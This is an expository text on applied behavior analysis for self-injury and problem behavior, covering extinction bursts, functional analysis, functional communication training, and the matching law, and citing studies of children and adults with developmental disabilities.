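Defenders of shock treatment have used the reappraisal in the ethical dispute over the treatment. *Contingent Electric Skin Shock*, an article on their side, cites the reappraisal against critics who rely on Sidman. However, weak evidence that side effects always occur does not show that they are rare, and Fontes and Shahan themselves asked for more research on when they occur and how long they last.

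### Why punishing is reinforcing

Sidman's premise about therapists follows from negative reinforcement. Watching a child hit himself distresses the therapist. If she slaps him and he stops, her distress ends, so she becomes more likely to slap him next time. The harmful effects tend to come later, perhaps when he refuses to get out of the car, and someone else may have to deal with them. If she instead teaches him to use a break card, she has to work for several sessions before she sees much benefit.

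A slap can look effective even when it does nothing. If a boy hits himself in short bouts, each bout will end soon whatever the therapist does, so if she slaps him when the hitting is at its worst, it will usually ease afterwards. She probably won't discover the mistake by remembering the last few slaps, but a reversal design can reveal it.

Sidman worried that a therapist who used shock couldn't tell whether she did so because nothing else worked or because shock had worked for her before. He doesn't describe an experiment on this, but it is a fair inference from the well-supported principle that people repeat what brings them relief. That principle applies to anything that ends an episode, including a teacher's habit of taking the worksheet away, so the fact that adults repeat a response because it brings relief doesn't mean the response is harmful. It is a reason, though, to have someone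 other than the therapist check whether a punisher is still necessary.

### Extinction bursts and aggression

Therapists who reinforce an alternative behavior often also use extinction, which means they stop reinforcing the problem behavior. The best-known side effect of extinction is the extinction burst, a temporary increase in the behavior after reinforcement stops. For example, if a boy hits himself to escape a worksheet and the therapist stops taking it away, he may hit himself more at first.

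Frustration may be part of the reason. *Frustrative nonreward*, a review of how animals respond when an expected reward doesn't come, describes experiments with two runways in a row. Animals ran faster in the second runway when food was unexpectedly missing from the first, though researchers have disagreed about why.

Hits per hour can also rise simply because the boy spends more time working. Suppose he hits himself once for every two minutes of work and each hit gets him a two-minute break, which makes 15 hits an hour. If the breaks stop and he still hits himself once for every two minutes of work, the count rises to 30. He is then hurting himself twice as often, even though work makes him hit no more readily than before.

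The other well-known side effect is extinction-induced aggression, an increase in aggression when reinforcement stops. Azrin, Hutchinson and Hake (1966), in *Extinction-induced aggression*, trained pigeons to peck a key, alternating periods with food and periods without it. When the food stopped, the pigeons attacked another pigeon nearby, and some attacked a stuffed model. They attacked for longer after more food deliveries, and for less time as more time passed since the last delivery.

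The experimenters ruled out several other explanations. The pigeons attacked even when they hadn't had to peck for the food, and birds raised in isolation also attacked, so they hadn't learned to attack by competing with other pigeons. The sight and sound of food they couldn't eat didn't produce attacks, and feeding them beforehand reduced the aggression. Azrin and colleagues concluded that the change from reinforcement to extinction is itself aversive. If so, a therapist who uses extinction to avoid doing anything unpleasant to a child still exposes the child to some unpleasantness.

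Lerman and Iwata (1995), in *Prevalence of the extinction burst and its attenuation during treatment*, examined 113 sets of data and found extinction bursts in 24%. The figure was 36% when extinction was the only treatment and 12% when therapists combined it with other procedures. Lerman, Iwata and Wallace (1999), in *Side effects of extinction*, examined 41 sets of data on self-injury and found bursts or increased aggression in nearly half. Both were substantially less common when extinction was part of a larger treatment package.

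A newer study by Muething and colleagues (2024) drew on 108 clinical files and, according to Behaviorist Book Club, also found bursts in 24% of cases. Clinical files include treatments that nobody would have chosen to publish, so the agreement makes it less likely that selective publication distorted the earlier figure. The bursts died down within a session, so a researcher who looked only at session averages could miss some of them.

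These figures favor combining extinction with reinforcement for an alternative, but they don't prove that the reinforcement prevented the bursts. Lerman and her colleagues reviewed existing cases rather than assigning treatments at random, so the people who received extinction alone may have differed in other ways. The other procedures also weren't all reinforcement for an alternative. It is hard to say whether punishment would have been worse, because Sidman gives no comparable counts for its side effects.

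The frequency of bursts also doesn't show how severe they are. Behaviorist Book Club reprints the abstract of a study of one adult with a developmental disability, whose self-injury let him escape things he disliked. When therapists began extinction, the self-injury rose and stayed high and variable for some time before settling at a low rate, and his aggression followed a similar pattern. When they withdrew extinction and later reintroduced it, he had another burst. Muething and colleagues likewise found that bursts got no smaller when therapists stopped the treatment and started it again.

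## Finding out what maintains a problem behavior

In the examples so far, the boy's hitting gets him a break from his worksheet. But in a busy classroom, one hit might end the work, bring a teacher over, and get him a favorite toy to calm him down. Any of these could keep the hitting going.

What a behavior looks like (its form) is a poor guide to the reinforcer that keeps it going (its function). Two children can hit their heads in the same way for different reinforcers, and the same reinforcer can maintain one child's screaming, biting and pencil throwing.

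A behavior's function also differs from its original cause. Suppose a girl starts hitting the side of her head during an ear infection, and her parents pick her up each time. After the infection clears, she may keep hitting herself because it still gets her picked up. Antibiotics might have stopped the hitting in the first week, but they won't now. Saying that attention maintains her hitting means only that she would eventually hit herself less if it no longer brought attention, not that she plans it.

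### The four conditions

Clinicians can look for what maintains a child's self-hitting by asking people who know him and watching what follows each hit. Watching can mislead them because almost any adult will react when a child hits himself, so attention will follow most hits whether or not it reinforces them. Behaviorist Book Club reports that, in work by Contreras and colleagues (2023), conclusions from observation matched those from experiments only about half the time.

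The experiment is called a functional analysis. A therapist arranges different situations and consequences for the problem behavior, then compares how often the behavior occurs under each. The standard version comes from Iwata, Dorsey and colleagues (1994), in *Toward a functional analysis of self-injury*, first published in 1982. They observed nine people with developmental disabilities in brief, repeated sessions under four conditions.

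The play condition is the control. The child has toys and plenty of attention, nobody asks him to do anything, and hitting himself changes nothing. He already has most of what hitting might get him, so he should rarely hit himself.

In the attention condition, he has toys but the therapist ignores him. When he hits himself, she comes over and tells him to stop because he'll hurt himself. If he hits himself more in this condition than in the play condition, attention probably reinforces the hitting, even though the attention sounds like a reprimand.

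In the demand condition, the therapist gives him learning tasks. When he hits himself, she stops the task and briefly turns away. If he hits himself more often in this condition, that suggests escape from the task is the reinforcer.

In the alone condition, he is in a room with no toys, tasks or company. Nobody responds to the hitting, so if it continues session after session, it probably produces its own reinforcement, such as a sensation. Behavior analysts call this automatic reinforcement.

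The attention and demand conditions both give the child a reason to want something and let the child get it by hitting. In his teaching slides, Iwata (2016) also assigns a different signal to each of the play, attention and demand conditions, which should help the child tell which consequence applies.

Self-injury varied a great deal among the first nine participants, and also from session to session in the same person. But for six of the nine, it was consistently higher in one condition, so much of the behavior that had looked erratic depended on the situation.

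A higher rate in one condition doesn't quite prove a function, because each condition changes both what comes before the behavior and what follows it. A boy who hits himself more in the demand condition might do so because hitting ends the work, or because work upsets him and he would hit himself whatever followed. Withholding the suspected reinforcer can separate these explanations. Behaviorist Book Club describes a study of three children whose self-injury had three different functions: attention, escape and automatic reinforcement. Self-injury fell only when the therapists withheld the reinforcer that the functional analysis had identified. For example, ignoring the child whose self-injury got him out of work did not reduce it.

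### What 152 analyses found

*The functions of self-injurious behavior* (1994) pools analyses of 152 people with developmental disabilities who were referred over 11 years for assessment or treatment of self-injury. The analyses took about 4,000 sessions, or 1,000 hours.

| What maintained the self-injury | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Escape from tasks or other unpleasant things | 58 | 38.1% |
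| Attention, or access to food or materials | 40 | 26.3% |
| Automatic reinforcement | 39 | 25.7% |
| More than one of these | 8 | 5.3% |
| Unclear | 7 | 4.6% |

In 98 of the 152 cases, or 64%, the only reinforcer identified was one that other people could control. For example, if a child hits himself because it gets him a break, his teacher can give him a break for doing something else. Reinforcing an alternative behavior has the most obvious chance of working in these cases.

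These people had all been referred, so the shares may not describe everyone who self-injures. The 95.4% success rate also calls for caution because it includes people who injured themselves at a high rate in every condition, a pattern that can suggest automatic reinforcement but doesn't show a difference between conditions. Even a clear pattern can still lead to the wrong conclusion, so it matters whether the treatment based on it works.

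### The same behavior and the same time-out

Suppose the boy and the girl are now in the same class, and each hits the side of their head about 20 times an hour. Functional analyses have shown that escape maintains his hitting and attention maintains hers, but their teacher doesn't know this. After every hit, she puts the child in time-out, a short period away from reinforcement. The child sits in a corner chair for two minutes with no worksheet and no one to talk to.

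The girl used to get the teacher's attention by hitting herself. Now each hit gets her a two-minute time-out without attention from anyone, so her hitting will probably fall. The boy's hitting used to get him a break from his worksheet, and time-out still gives him one. At 20 hits an hour, he spends 40 minutes of each hour away from the worksheet, so his hitting may well rise. If the teacher adds the two children's hits together, she might see no change and decide that time-out has no effect.

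Direct evidence supports the boy's half of this example. In the demand condition, the therapist responds to each hit with a brief break from work, labeled a time-out in Iwata's slides. So when escape maintains a person's self-injury, a short time-out from tasks reinforces it. Escape maintained self-injury in the largest group of the 152.

Time-out can backfire in other ways too. When therapists in a study by Solnick and colleagues (1977) used time-out to reduce a six-year-old autistic girl's tantrums, the tantrums increased substantially, mainly because she could make repetitive, self-stimulating movements during the time-out. The researchers also found that the effect of time-out on a 16-year-old boy, whose spitting and self-injury hadn't responded to it before, depended heavily on the setting he was removed from. Behaviorist Book Club's *Some determinants of the reinforcing and punishing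 effects of timeout* explains that time-out punishes only if the ordinary room is better than the place where the child is sent.

That could matter for the girl in the classroom. If her teacher rarely speaks to her except when she hits herself, sending her to the chair takes little attention away from her. And if the teacher has to hold her there and tell her to sit still, the girl is getting attention in the chair too.

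### Whether functional analysis reduced punishment

A therapist who doesn't know what maintains a behavior has to use a punisher or reward strong enough to outweigh the unknown reinforcer. Knowing the function gives her more options. *Functional Analysis of Problem Behavior* (Iwata, 2010) lists removing what makes the reinforcer valuable, withholding the reinforcer, and replacing the behavior. For the boy, that could mean easier worksheets, no more breaks for hitting, and teaching him to ask for a break, none of which requires a punisher.

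Pelios, Morren and colleagues (1999), in *The impact of functional analysis methodology on treatment choice*, examined whether functional analysis had moved published research on treating self-injury and aggression away from punishment. They found that once experimenters had identified what maintained the behavior, they tended to choose reinforcement-based treatments over punishment-based ones.

A count of publications covers only what researchers did and managed to publish. It can't show what happened in ordinary schools and institutions, where few people write up their treatments, or that the analysis caused the choice of treatment. Researchers who already disliked punishment may have been more willing to spend hours looking for an alternative, and journals may have become less willing to publish studies that used punishment.

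According to Behaviorist Book Club, Matson and colleagues (1989) read 382 studies from 1967 to 1987 and found that painful punishment became less common while positive methods became more common. The standard form of functional analysis arrived only in 1982, so it also can't explain the early part of that change.

Behaviorist Book Club's *The relationship between functional assessment and treatment selection for aggressive behaviors* reprints the abstract of a 1993 review by Hile and colleagues. In research on treating aggression from 1979 through 1990, they found that functional assessment and skill training both increased, but the use of intrusive procedures didn't fall. This points the other way from Pelios and colleagues' finding but doesn't flatly contradict it, because functional assessment is a broader term that includes interviews and observation, and "intrusive" may cover more than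 punishment. Still, it suggests that knowing more about causes wasn't enough to make researchers give up harsh treatments.

Functional analysis probably contributed to the shift by giving therapists something else to try, but the publication counts are weak evidence of how much it contributed. A proper test would be to give functional analysis results to randomly chosen treatment teams and compare the treatments they choose with those chosen by other teams.

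Clinicians can also shift toward reinforcement without teaching an alternative behavior. *Replacement behaviors for identified functions of challenging behaviors* (2011) reviewed 176 functional assessment studies and found that reinforcement was by far the most common treatment. The most common kind was noncontingent reinforcement, in which the therapist gives the reinforcer on a schedule regardless of what the person does. The second most common was DRO, which reinforces the absence of the problem behavior. Neither requires the person to learn a new response. Research on punishment has also continued, and another review listed by Behaviorist Book Club examined 59 studies of punishment procedures published between 2014 and 2023.

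### Risk and time

The most serious objection to a functional analysis is that the therapist creates situations in which she expects a child to hurt himself, then gives him what he wants when he does. Its defenders reply that he is already hurting himself at home and at school, and that a treatment based on a wrong guess about the cause could prolong this for months. That's a good argument for a short, supervised experiment, but not for allowing more injury than the experiment needs. Therapists can arrange a medical examination beforehand, use protective equipment and agree on a level of injury at which they will stop.

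A latency-based analysis reduces the number of hits by ending each session at the first one. The therapist records how long that hit took to occur. If the boy hits himself after about 20 seconds in every demand session but goes five minutes without hitting himself in play sessions, the difference is clear after only a few hits. But he experiences the consequence only once per session, so quick hitting could reflect how much he dislikes the work more than what he has learned about getting out of it.

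The time an assessment takes is a problem even when there's little danger. In the 152-case summary, an assessment took an average of 26 sessions and 6.5 hours, and the longest took 16.5 hours. A brief functional analysis uses only one or two short sessions of each condition, so it can fit into a single clinic visit. It is more likely to be wrong for someone like the original nine participants, whose self-injury varied from session to session, because one unusual session could decide the result.

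Therapists can also save time by breaking the analysis into short trials and recording only whether the behavior occurs in each one. *Toward Maximizing Assessment Efficiency* combines these trials with a competing stimulus assessment, which is used to find items that reduce the problem behavior while the person has them.

### Artificial conditions and unclear results

A therapist's attention in a clinic may matter less to a child than his mother's, and the tasks may be easier than the ones he gets at school. As Behaviorist Book Club notes, Lang and colleagues (2008) found that results can differ between clinic and classroom. But artificial conditions make it possible to separate events that usually happen together. A caregiver can also run the sessions with materials from home, which makes them less artificial while keeping the comparison.

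The standard conditions sometimes leave out the one that would show what maintains the behavior. Hagopian, Wilson and Wilder describe a six-year-old autistic child whose problem behavior was highest in the play condition, where it should have been lowest. Receiving attention seemed to set it off. They ran a second analysis with two new conditions. In one, problem behavior let the child escape attention, and in the other, a tangible condition, it produced preferred items. The behavior was higher in both. A therapist who assumed the play condition was a valid control would have missed that the child was trying to escape attention.

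Other cases need a different experimental design. *Minimizing resurgence of destructive behavior using behavioral momentum theory* describes Erica, whose destructive behavior was clearly higher when it got her preferred items but varied from session to session when it got her out of demands. The results still varied when the therapists alternated only the escape and play conditions, so they switched to a reversal design and found more destructive behavior in the escape condition. They treated the two functions separately.

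Persistence of this kind is reasonable, but a therapist who keeps changing the design until a difference appears is more likely to find one by chance. For Erica, a successful treatment for escape would be better evidence than the last graph alone.

### Starting with an interview

Hanley and colleagues (2014) counted at least 435 studies through 2012 that used functional analysis, at least 117 of them with autistic people. They complained that these studies often tested one variable at a time and that useful techniques were scattered across different papers. Few studies, if any, had shown the whole process from assessment to finished treatment.

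Their alternative is an interview-informed analysis. A therapist asks caregivers what usually happens before and after the problem behavior, then builds a single test condition that combines the suspected reinforcers. In the control condition, the child has all of those reinforcers whether or not the problem behavior occurs.

*Cortisol as a Biomarker for Stress* used test conditions based on an interview, observation and a check of what each participant liked. Boris had a minute of free time with an iPad before each session. An adult then took it away, in a room with toys to put in bins and laundry to fold. Horace also lost his iPad, but his work was identifying things at a table. These sessions probably resembled ordinary life more than a standard set of tasks.

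The dispute is over combining the reinforcers. If someone like Boris does more damage when it gets him both the iPad and a break from tidying up, he might want the iPad, the break or both. Critics of the combined test worry that one of these may have no effect and that his parents will provide it unnecessarily. Supporters can reply that a break with nothing to do may be worth little to him, so a standard demand condition, which offers only the break, could wrongly suggest that escape doesn't matter.

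A therapist could find out who is right about one child by testing the break alone, the iPad alone, and then both together. But this requires much of the work that the interview was supposed to save. If treatment with both reinforcers succeeds and the child's parents can keep it up, the testing may not be worth the trouble. If they can't keep it up, it is important to know which reinforcer they can leave out.

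It is less clear whether the choice of assessment changes the outcome of treatment. According to an abstract reprinted by Behaviorist Book Club, a review of research from 1964 to 2000 found behavioral treatments for self-injury highly effective, particularly when based on a functional assessment. *Assessment and Treatment of Maladaptive Behaviors*, a dissertation that combined results from many studies, found that the type of assessment made no difference to how well treatment worked. Both findings can be true if knowing a behavior's function helps and several methods can identify it. However, therapists may save the most thorough analyses for their hardest cases, which would make those analyses look less useful than they are.

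## Replacing problem behavior with a request

In functional communication training (FCT), a form of DRA, the alternative response is a request for the reinforcer that maintained the problem behavior. Once a functional analysis has shown that breaks from worksheets maintain the boy's hitting, a therapist can teach him to ask for a break by using his break card instead. The girl whose hitting gets her attention might learn to say "Play with me, please."

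Giving the boy a sweet for sitting quietly would not be FCT. It might work if he likes sweets enough, but he would still have the worksheet in front of him, and hitting would still be the only way he knows to get rid of it.

FCT also tends to teach fewer requests than general communication training does. *Establishing Functional Communication Responses and Mands* (Dawson, Zangrillo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 98 studies that taught people to make requests, some to reduce problem behavior and some only to improve communication. Researchers taught a single request in 58% of the cases where the goal was to reduce problem behavior, but in only 12.5% of the others, where they more often taught four or more. A child can therefore complete FCT successfully and still be unable to request other things, such as a drink.

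Like other ways of reinforcing an alternative, FCT mainly suits behavior that other people reinforce, because a therapist usually can't withhold a sensation that reinforces other behavior or provide it on request.

### Carr and Durand's experiment

Carr and Durand (1985), in *Reducing behavior problems through functional communication training*, introduced the treatment with four children with developmental disabilities, whose problem behavior included aggression, tantrums and self-injury. In the first of two experiments, they varied task difficulty and adult attention, and found that difficult tasks and low attention both made problem behavior more likely. Unlike a standard functional analysis, the experiment didn't vary what followed the behavior, so they had to infer that a child who hit or screamed during difficult tasks was trying to escape them.

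In the second experiment, the children learned phrases that matched the apparent reasons for their problem behavior. *Functional Communication Training* (Tiger, Hanley and Bruzek, 2008), a practical guide for therapists, describes the two phrases. Children whose problem behavior seemed to get them attention learned to ask "Am I doing good work?", and the teacher responded with attention. Children who seemed to be escaping difficult tasks learned to say "I don't understand", and the teacher helped them. Problem behavior fell substantially in all four children.

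By itself, that result could have several explanations. The children had received extra teaching, they had something new to say, and an adult now answered them whenever they said it. A child who is busy talking may also have less time to scream.

To check whether extra teaching or conversation had caused the improvement, Carr and Durand also taught irrelevant phrases. A child who had trouble with difficult tasks, for example, learned to ask "Am I doing good work?" The adult replied with praise, but the task stayed as hard as before. Problem behavior stayed high with the irrelevant phrases and fell with the relevant ones. Both kinds of phrase involved teaching and conversation, so both should have worked if those had caused the improvement.

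The children who said "I don't understand" got help, although the reinforcer for their problem behavior was supposedly escape. On a strict definition of FCT, the request should have ended the task. Help probably worked because it made the task easier, so the children had less reason to escape it. Help wouldn't do much for a boy who understands his worksheet but finds it boring.

### Teaching the request

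The therapist starts by choosing a request that is easier than the problem behavior. Tiger and colleagues cite an experiment by Horner and Day (1991) in which signing a single word replaced problem behavior but signing a whole sentence did not. Strangers should also be able to understand the request. In a study by Durand (1999), five people with disabilities learned to make requests with speech-output devices. They then used the devices in public places such as a mall food court, where untrained adults responded appropriately.

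Although the boy can use speech from across a room, a card is often better at first because a therapist can guide his hand to it but can't make him say a word. He can learn longer requests later. When Hernandez and colleagues (2007) taught young children to ask for things in a full polite sentence, the children were more likely to use the same sentence for other things than children who had learned single words.

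Next, the therapist gives the child a reason to ask. She presents a worksheet to the boy, or takes a toy away from a child who hits to get toys. Arranging these moments lets the child practice far more often than waiting for them to arise during the school day, but he may need further teaching before he asks in ordinary situations.

At first, she puts down the worksheet, immediately guides the boy's hand to the card, and takes the worksheet away. The *Michigan Autism Training Video Treatment Manual* (Fisher, Greer and Fuhrman, 2015) recommends this because the longer a child goes without the reinforcer, the more likely a burst of problem behavior becomes. For a child who is escaping demands, however, the prompt is one more demand.

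The therapist then fades the prompts. She can guide the boy's hand more and more lightly. For spoken requests, she can do as Carr and Durand did and say the words for the child to repeat, gradually lowering her voice to a whisper. She can also wait a little longer before each prompt. In *Behavioral Assessment and Treatment via Telehealth for Children with Autism*, parents whom therapists coached by video waited five seconds for their child to ask. If the child didn't, they gave a spoken prompt, then showed the child what to do, then guided the child physically.

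Some children learn to wait for a prompt before making a request. The therapists in *Addressing Prompt Dependency in the Treatment of Challenging Behavior* taught a girl called Scarlett to press "Toys, please" on an iPad. Pressing it got her the toys for 30 seconds whether or not someone had prompted her, so she had little reason to ask on her own while the prompts came immediately. When the therapists gradually delayed the prompts, she could get the toys sooner by asking first.

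At first, every request should work immediately. It is also important that the therapist use extinction for the problem behavior. *Differential Reinforcement without Extinction* cites 11 cases in which therapists tried FCT while problem behavior still earned the same reinforcer, and problem behavior did not fall by 90% in any of those cases.

The boy might also learn to hit himself and then touch the card, since the break would follow both. Fisher and colleagues advise delaying the reinforcer if problem behavior occurs just before it, and suggest at least three seconds without problem behavior before requests work again. This may be more cautious than necessary. In a study described by Dawson and colleagues, therapists prompted the request right after problem behavior, and the participants did not learn to do the two in sequence.

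A child who asks his therapist for a break won't necessarily ask his mother. She may have been giving in to his hitting for years, so her presence can signal that hitting works. Tiger and colleagues recommend teaching with several people and with materials from the places where the child will need the request. Durand and Carr, in *Functional communication training to reduce challenging behavior*, taught three students to ask for help, and at least one of them to ask for attention, in place of their problem behavior. Three trainers did the initial teaching, and all three students later used their requests in the classroom.

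### Why requests reduce problem behavior

FCT could work because the request competes with hitting. Both get the boy a break, but touching a card is easier and doesn't hurt, and after extinction begins, only touching the card gets him a break. Horner and Day's result fits this explanation, since the person could get the same thing in both conditions and only the effort of asking changed.

Teaching a child to request a break could also work by reducing how much he wants one. A boy who has just had three breaks in ten minutes has less reason to hit himself for a fourth. Fisher and colleagues seem to think this is important, because they say that for very dangerous behavior, such as eye poking, it may be better to drop the request and give the reinforcer on a timer. If a therapist waits for a request that doesn't come, the child is left wanting something he used to get by hurting himself. A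 timer limits the wait. Dawson and colleagues cite research in which shorter waits led to faster reductions in problem behavior and fewer bursts of it.

People may also benefit from controlling when the reinforcer comes. The boy can ask for a break when the work becomes too much for him, which a timer can't detect. Carr and Durand's results with irrelevant phrases show that control over an adult's behavior isn't enough by itself, because those children could get praise whenever they asked for it. But the results can't separate the other explanations, because a relevant phrase gives the child an easier way to get what he wants, leaves him wanting it less and lets him choose when to get it.

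To separate the effect of the breaks from the effect of controlling them, a therapist could record when the boy's requests earn him breaks in one session, then give him breaks at the same times in the next session whatever he does. If he hits himself just as rarely, the breaks are enough without the requests. If he hits himself more, control may matter, or some breaks may have come just after a hit and reinforced it. The therapist could prevent such accidental reinforcement by holding back any break that comes due within a few seconds of a hit.

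A timer works only while somebody runs it, but the boy can take his card to a new teacher. That would be a reason to teach the request even if the timer worked equally well.

### Asking to be left alone

FCT is harder when the person wants to get away from other people, because the therapist who teaches the request is part of what the person wants to escape. Slocum, Gottlieb and colleagues (2024), in *Assessment and Treatment of Target Behavior Maintained by Social Avoidance*, treated five autistic people with intellectual disabilities, aged 13 to 19, who were aggressive and injured themselves or damaged property. In one condition of the functional analysis, a therapist talked continuously to each of them and also touched three of them. When problem behavior occurred, she stopped for 30 seconds. All five showed more problem behavior in this condition than in the control condition.

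The therapists then tried one kind of contact at a time, such as standing close, asking questions or giving high fives, and timed how long each took to set off problem behavior. Touch quickly set off problem behavior in everyone, but the order of the other kinds of contact varied from person to person. The reaction to touch complicates FCT when a therapist guides someone's hand to a card.

Treatment generally started with the contact each person minded least and moved on to contact they minded more. During this stage, a request earned something to eat, while problem behavior still made the therapist go away. With four of the five people, the therapists also tried to make their company more pleasant by bringing snacks or favorite items. This was enough for Chris, a 13-year-old whose problem behavior fell even though it still got him left alone. His therapists stopped there because they judged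 that he could tolerate enough contact for everyday life.

The other four went on to FCT with extinction. They could now get 30 to 120 seconds without contact by speaking, pressing a button or handing over a card to request it, while problem behavior got them nothing. This worked for three of them (Vincent, Kelsey and Miles). When the therapists went back to the earlier arrangement, problem behavior eventually returned in all three, though only weakly in Vincent. It fell again when the therapists resumed FCT.

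The comparison resembles Carr and Durand's, because Slocum and colleagues replaced a request for food with a request for what the person wanted. But they changed the consequences of problem behavior at the same time, so extinction could account for much of the improvement. They also didn't have enough data to report how often anyone made a request. Kelsey, for example, may have stopped hitting people without making many more requests to be left alone.

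Functional communication training (FCT) failed for Mike, a 15-year-old with a severe intellectual disability. His problem behavior was low when nobody interacted with him and high when his therapists returned to FCT, so they seem to have been right that he wanted to be left alone. Identifying the function of his behavior and teaching him a matching request were not enough. Without a count of his requests, we cannot tell whether he rarely pressed the button to make them or pressed it and attacked people anyway.

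These were also patients whose clinicians had chosen this treatment, and the therapists honored every request. That isn't always possible in ordinary life, where a teenager who doesn't want to be touched will still need to see a dentist. Slocum and colleagues argue that treatment should ideally make being around other people less unpleasant for the person, as well as teach them a way to ask people to leave.

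### Rewarding someone for making demands

FCT changes what the boy has to do to get a break, which he was already getting by hitting himself. A parent might object that this teaches a child to order adults around, but wanting a break from hard work is not a fault that needs treatment. If adults stopped giving him breaks for hitting himself and also refused his requests, he would have no way to get one and might try something worse.

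The objection is stronger when it concerns how often he asks. Suppose he gets a two-minute break for every request and asks again after 30 seconds of work. He will make 24 requests an hour and work for only 12 minutes. He might never hit himself and still learn almost nothing at school. Fisher and colleagues warn that some children ask for a break from every task and others ask for attention when a parent is busy with a baby. Hagopian, Boelter and Jarmolowicz (2011), in *Reinforcement Schedule Thinning Following Functional Communication Training*, note that requests can become so frequent that reinforcing all of them is impractical.

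In the interview *Ellen P. Reese*, the interviewer raises a similar complaint with Reese, a behavior analyst, that FCT may reduce problem behavior while the learner does little or no work. Reese agrees that nobody would accept that outcome. She says the therapist has to build up constructive behavior at the same time, with plenty of reinforcement. For the boy, that could mean praise and a longer break for finishing a few sums, and help when he asks for it so he can keep going. When a parent can't give attention, Fisher and colleagues suggest offering something else the child likes, such as a favorite video game. Most families will still need to refuse some requests eventually, and the child has to learn to cope with that without going back to hitting.

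## How reinforcement and effort decide between two responses

If behavior analysts are right about choice, the boy will hand over a card instead of hitting to the extent that the card gets him more for less effort. He may keep hitting if that works immediately, while he has to look for the card and it works only half the time. The card being more polite doesn't by itself make him more likely to use it. Praise for asking nicely can help if he likes praise, because it adds to what the card gets him.

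### A formula with several dimensions

The simple matching law compares only how often two responses produce reinforcers. A common extension multiplies that comparison by others:

B1/B2 = (R1/R2) × (A1/A2) × (Q1/Q2) × (D2/D1) × (E2/E1)

B is the rate of responding and R is the rate of reinforcement, as in the simple law. A is the amount of each reinforcer, such as the length of a break. Q is its quality, meaning how much the person values it when the amounts are equal. D is the delay between the response and the reinforcer, and E is the effort the response takes. The delay and effort ratios are inverted because a longer delay or more effort makes a response less attractive.

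Suppose the girl gets attention three times as often for hitting as for asking, and everything else is equal. The ratio of hits to requests should be 3, so hits make up 75% of the total. Her teacher then starts giving her 120 seconds of attention after a request and 10 seconds after a hit. If hitting still gets attention three times as often, the ratio becomes 3 × 10/120, or 0.25. That is one hit for every four requests, so the predicted share of hits falls to 20%.

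The formula assumes that people respond to each difference in full proportion, which they often don't. The generalized matching equation allows for this. For rate alone, it is

log(B1/B2) = a log(R1/R2) + log b

Here a is the person's sensitivity to the difference in rate, and b is a bias toward one response for any other reason. *Within-Session Matching Analyses to Quantify the Effects of Individualized Preferred Interactions* gives about 0.8 as a typical value of a in animal experiments. A value below 1 means that animals choose the better option less than strict matching predicts, and *Entropy-based metrics for predicting choice behavior based on local response to reward* reports that most studies find this.

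Each dimension can have its own sensitivity. If the girl's sensitivity is 0.8 for both rate and duration, her predicted share of hits is 71% before the change and 25% after it. If she mainly wants the teacher to look up, and her sensitivity to duration is only 0.4, two minutes of attention has less effect and her predicted share after the change is 47%.

Effort and quality are hard to measure because they have no natural unit. If a researcher infers quality from how a child divides her behavior, the formula will fit whatever the child does, so quality has to be measured in a separate test. An immediate reinforcer has a delay of zero, and the formula would then divide by zero. Researchers usually replace D with something like 1 + kD, where k reflects how much waiting reduces the reinforcer's value.

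The formula also breaks down when every response works. Randall and Briggs describe a typical treatment in which problem behavior gets a 30-second break and the alternative gets 60 seconds. If each request and each hit produces one break, the ratio of breaks always equals the ratio of responses, and the formula becomes

B1/B2 = (B1/B2) × 2

where B1 is requests. No mixture of the two responses can satisfy this, so the child has to do only one of them. The formula doesn't say which one. Requests pay better, but a child who only ever hits has no chance to find that out, which is one reason therapists prompt the first requests.

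Actual choices on ratio schedules are usually less extreme. *Large-N Rat Data Enables Phenotyping of Risky Decision-Making* describes a gambling task in which rats would earn the most food by always choosing one option, but few rats did so.

### Effort, schedule and delay

*The effects of response efficiency on functionally equivalent competing behaviors* (Horner and Day, 1991) uses "efficiency" to mean the combination of the effort a response takes, its schedule of reinforcement and the delay before the reinforcer arrives. The paper reports three experiments, one on each of these factors.

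In the effort experiment, signing a single word replaced problem behavior, but signing a sentence didn't. The second experiment varied the number of requests needed to get the reinforcer, and the third varied the delay before it came. In each case, the new request replaced problem behavior only in its more efficient form. Horner's group had already compared an easy request with a laborious one in 1990, with one student, and only the easy one replaced his aggression.

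The inefficient requests in these experiments served the same function as the problem behavior, because they produced the same reinforcer. A therapist who sees a child ignore his new request might conclude that the functional analysis was wrong, when the request is actually too much work. Each experiment involved only one person, though, so the results show that effort, schedule and delay can each determine which response a person uses, but not how much extra delay would offset the advantage of an easier response.

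In 2001, Richman, Wacker and Winborn varied how much effort a young child with developmental delays needed to make a request. Positive reinforcement maintained the child's problem behavior. The child could choose between responses that took different amounts of effort, and the results again suggested that effort can affect how well functional communication training works.

Problem behavior can become more efficient too. Van Camp and colleagues measured how long a pupil called Tacita screamed for each reinforcer and how much she screamed overall. Both measures matter because a child who used to scream for a minute to get a toy may learn that two seconds is enough. Her total screaming would then fall, which would look like an improvement on a graph, even though screaming had become a more efficient way to get the toy.

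### Paying more for the alternative

*An Investigation of Differential Reinforcement of Alternative Behavior Without Extinction* (Athens and Vollmer, 2010) is the most direct test of the formula's practical use. Athens and Vollmer treated seven children with developmental disabilities while problem behavior continued to produce reinforcement. They took the first seven children referred to them whose problem behavior other people reinforced, rather than selecting easy cases.

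Both responses were reinforced on variable-interval schedules averaging 20 seconds. In the baseline, each response earned the same reinforcer, usually for 30 seconds. The formula predicts an even split, and a child who divided his responses about evenly would have earned all the available reinforcers. But all seven children showed more problem behavior than appropriate behavior.

The therapists then changed what each response earned.

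| Child | Appropriate behavior earned | Problem behavior earned | What happened to problem behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justin | 30-second break | 10-second break | Fell slightly but stayed more frequent than compliance |
| Justin | 45-second break | 5-second break | Fell to a low rate |
| Lana | A toy for 30 seconds | The same toy for 10 seconds | Fell to zero |
| Justin | Break with one favorite toy | Break with a less preferred toy | Fell, then rose again |
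| Justin | Break with three favorite toys | Break with a less preferred toy | Fell below compliance |
| Kenneth | Praise | A reprimand | Fell at first, then varied |
| Kenneth | Praise, hugs and tickles | A reprimand | Fell further |
| Corey and Henry | Toy (Corey) or break (Henry) immediately | The same after 30 seconds | Stayed more frequent than requests |
| Corey and Henry | Toy (Corey) or break (Henry) immediately | The same after 60 seconds | Fell, to zero for Henry |
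| George and Clark | 30 seconds of better attention (George) or a better toy (Clark), immediately | 5 seconds of a worse one, after 10 seconds | Fell quickly |

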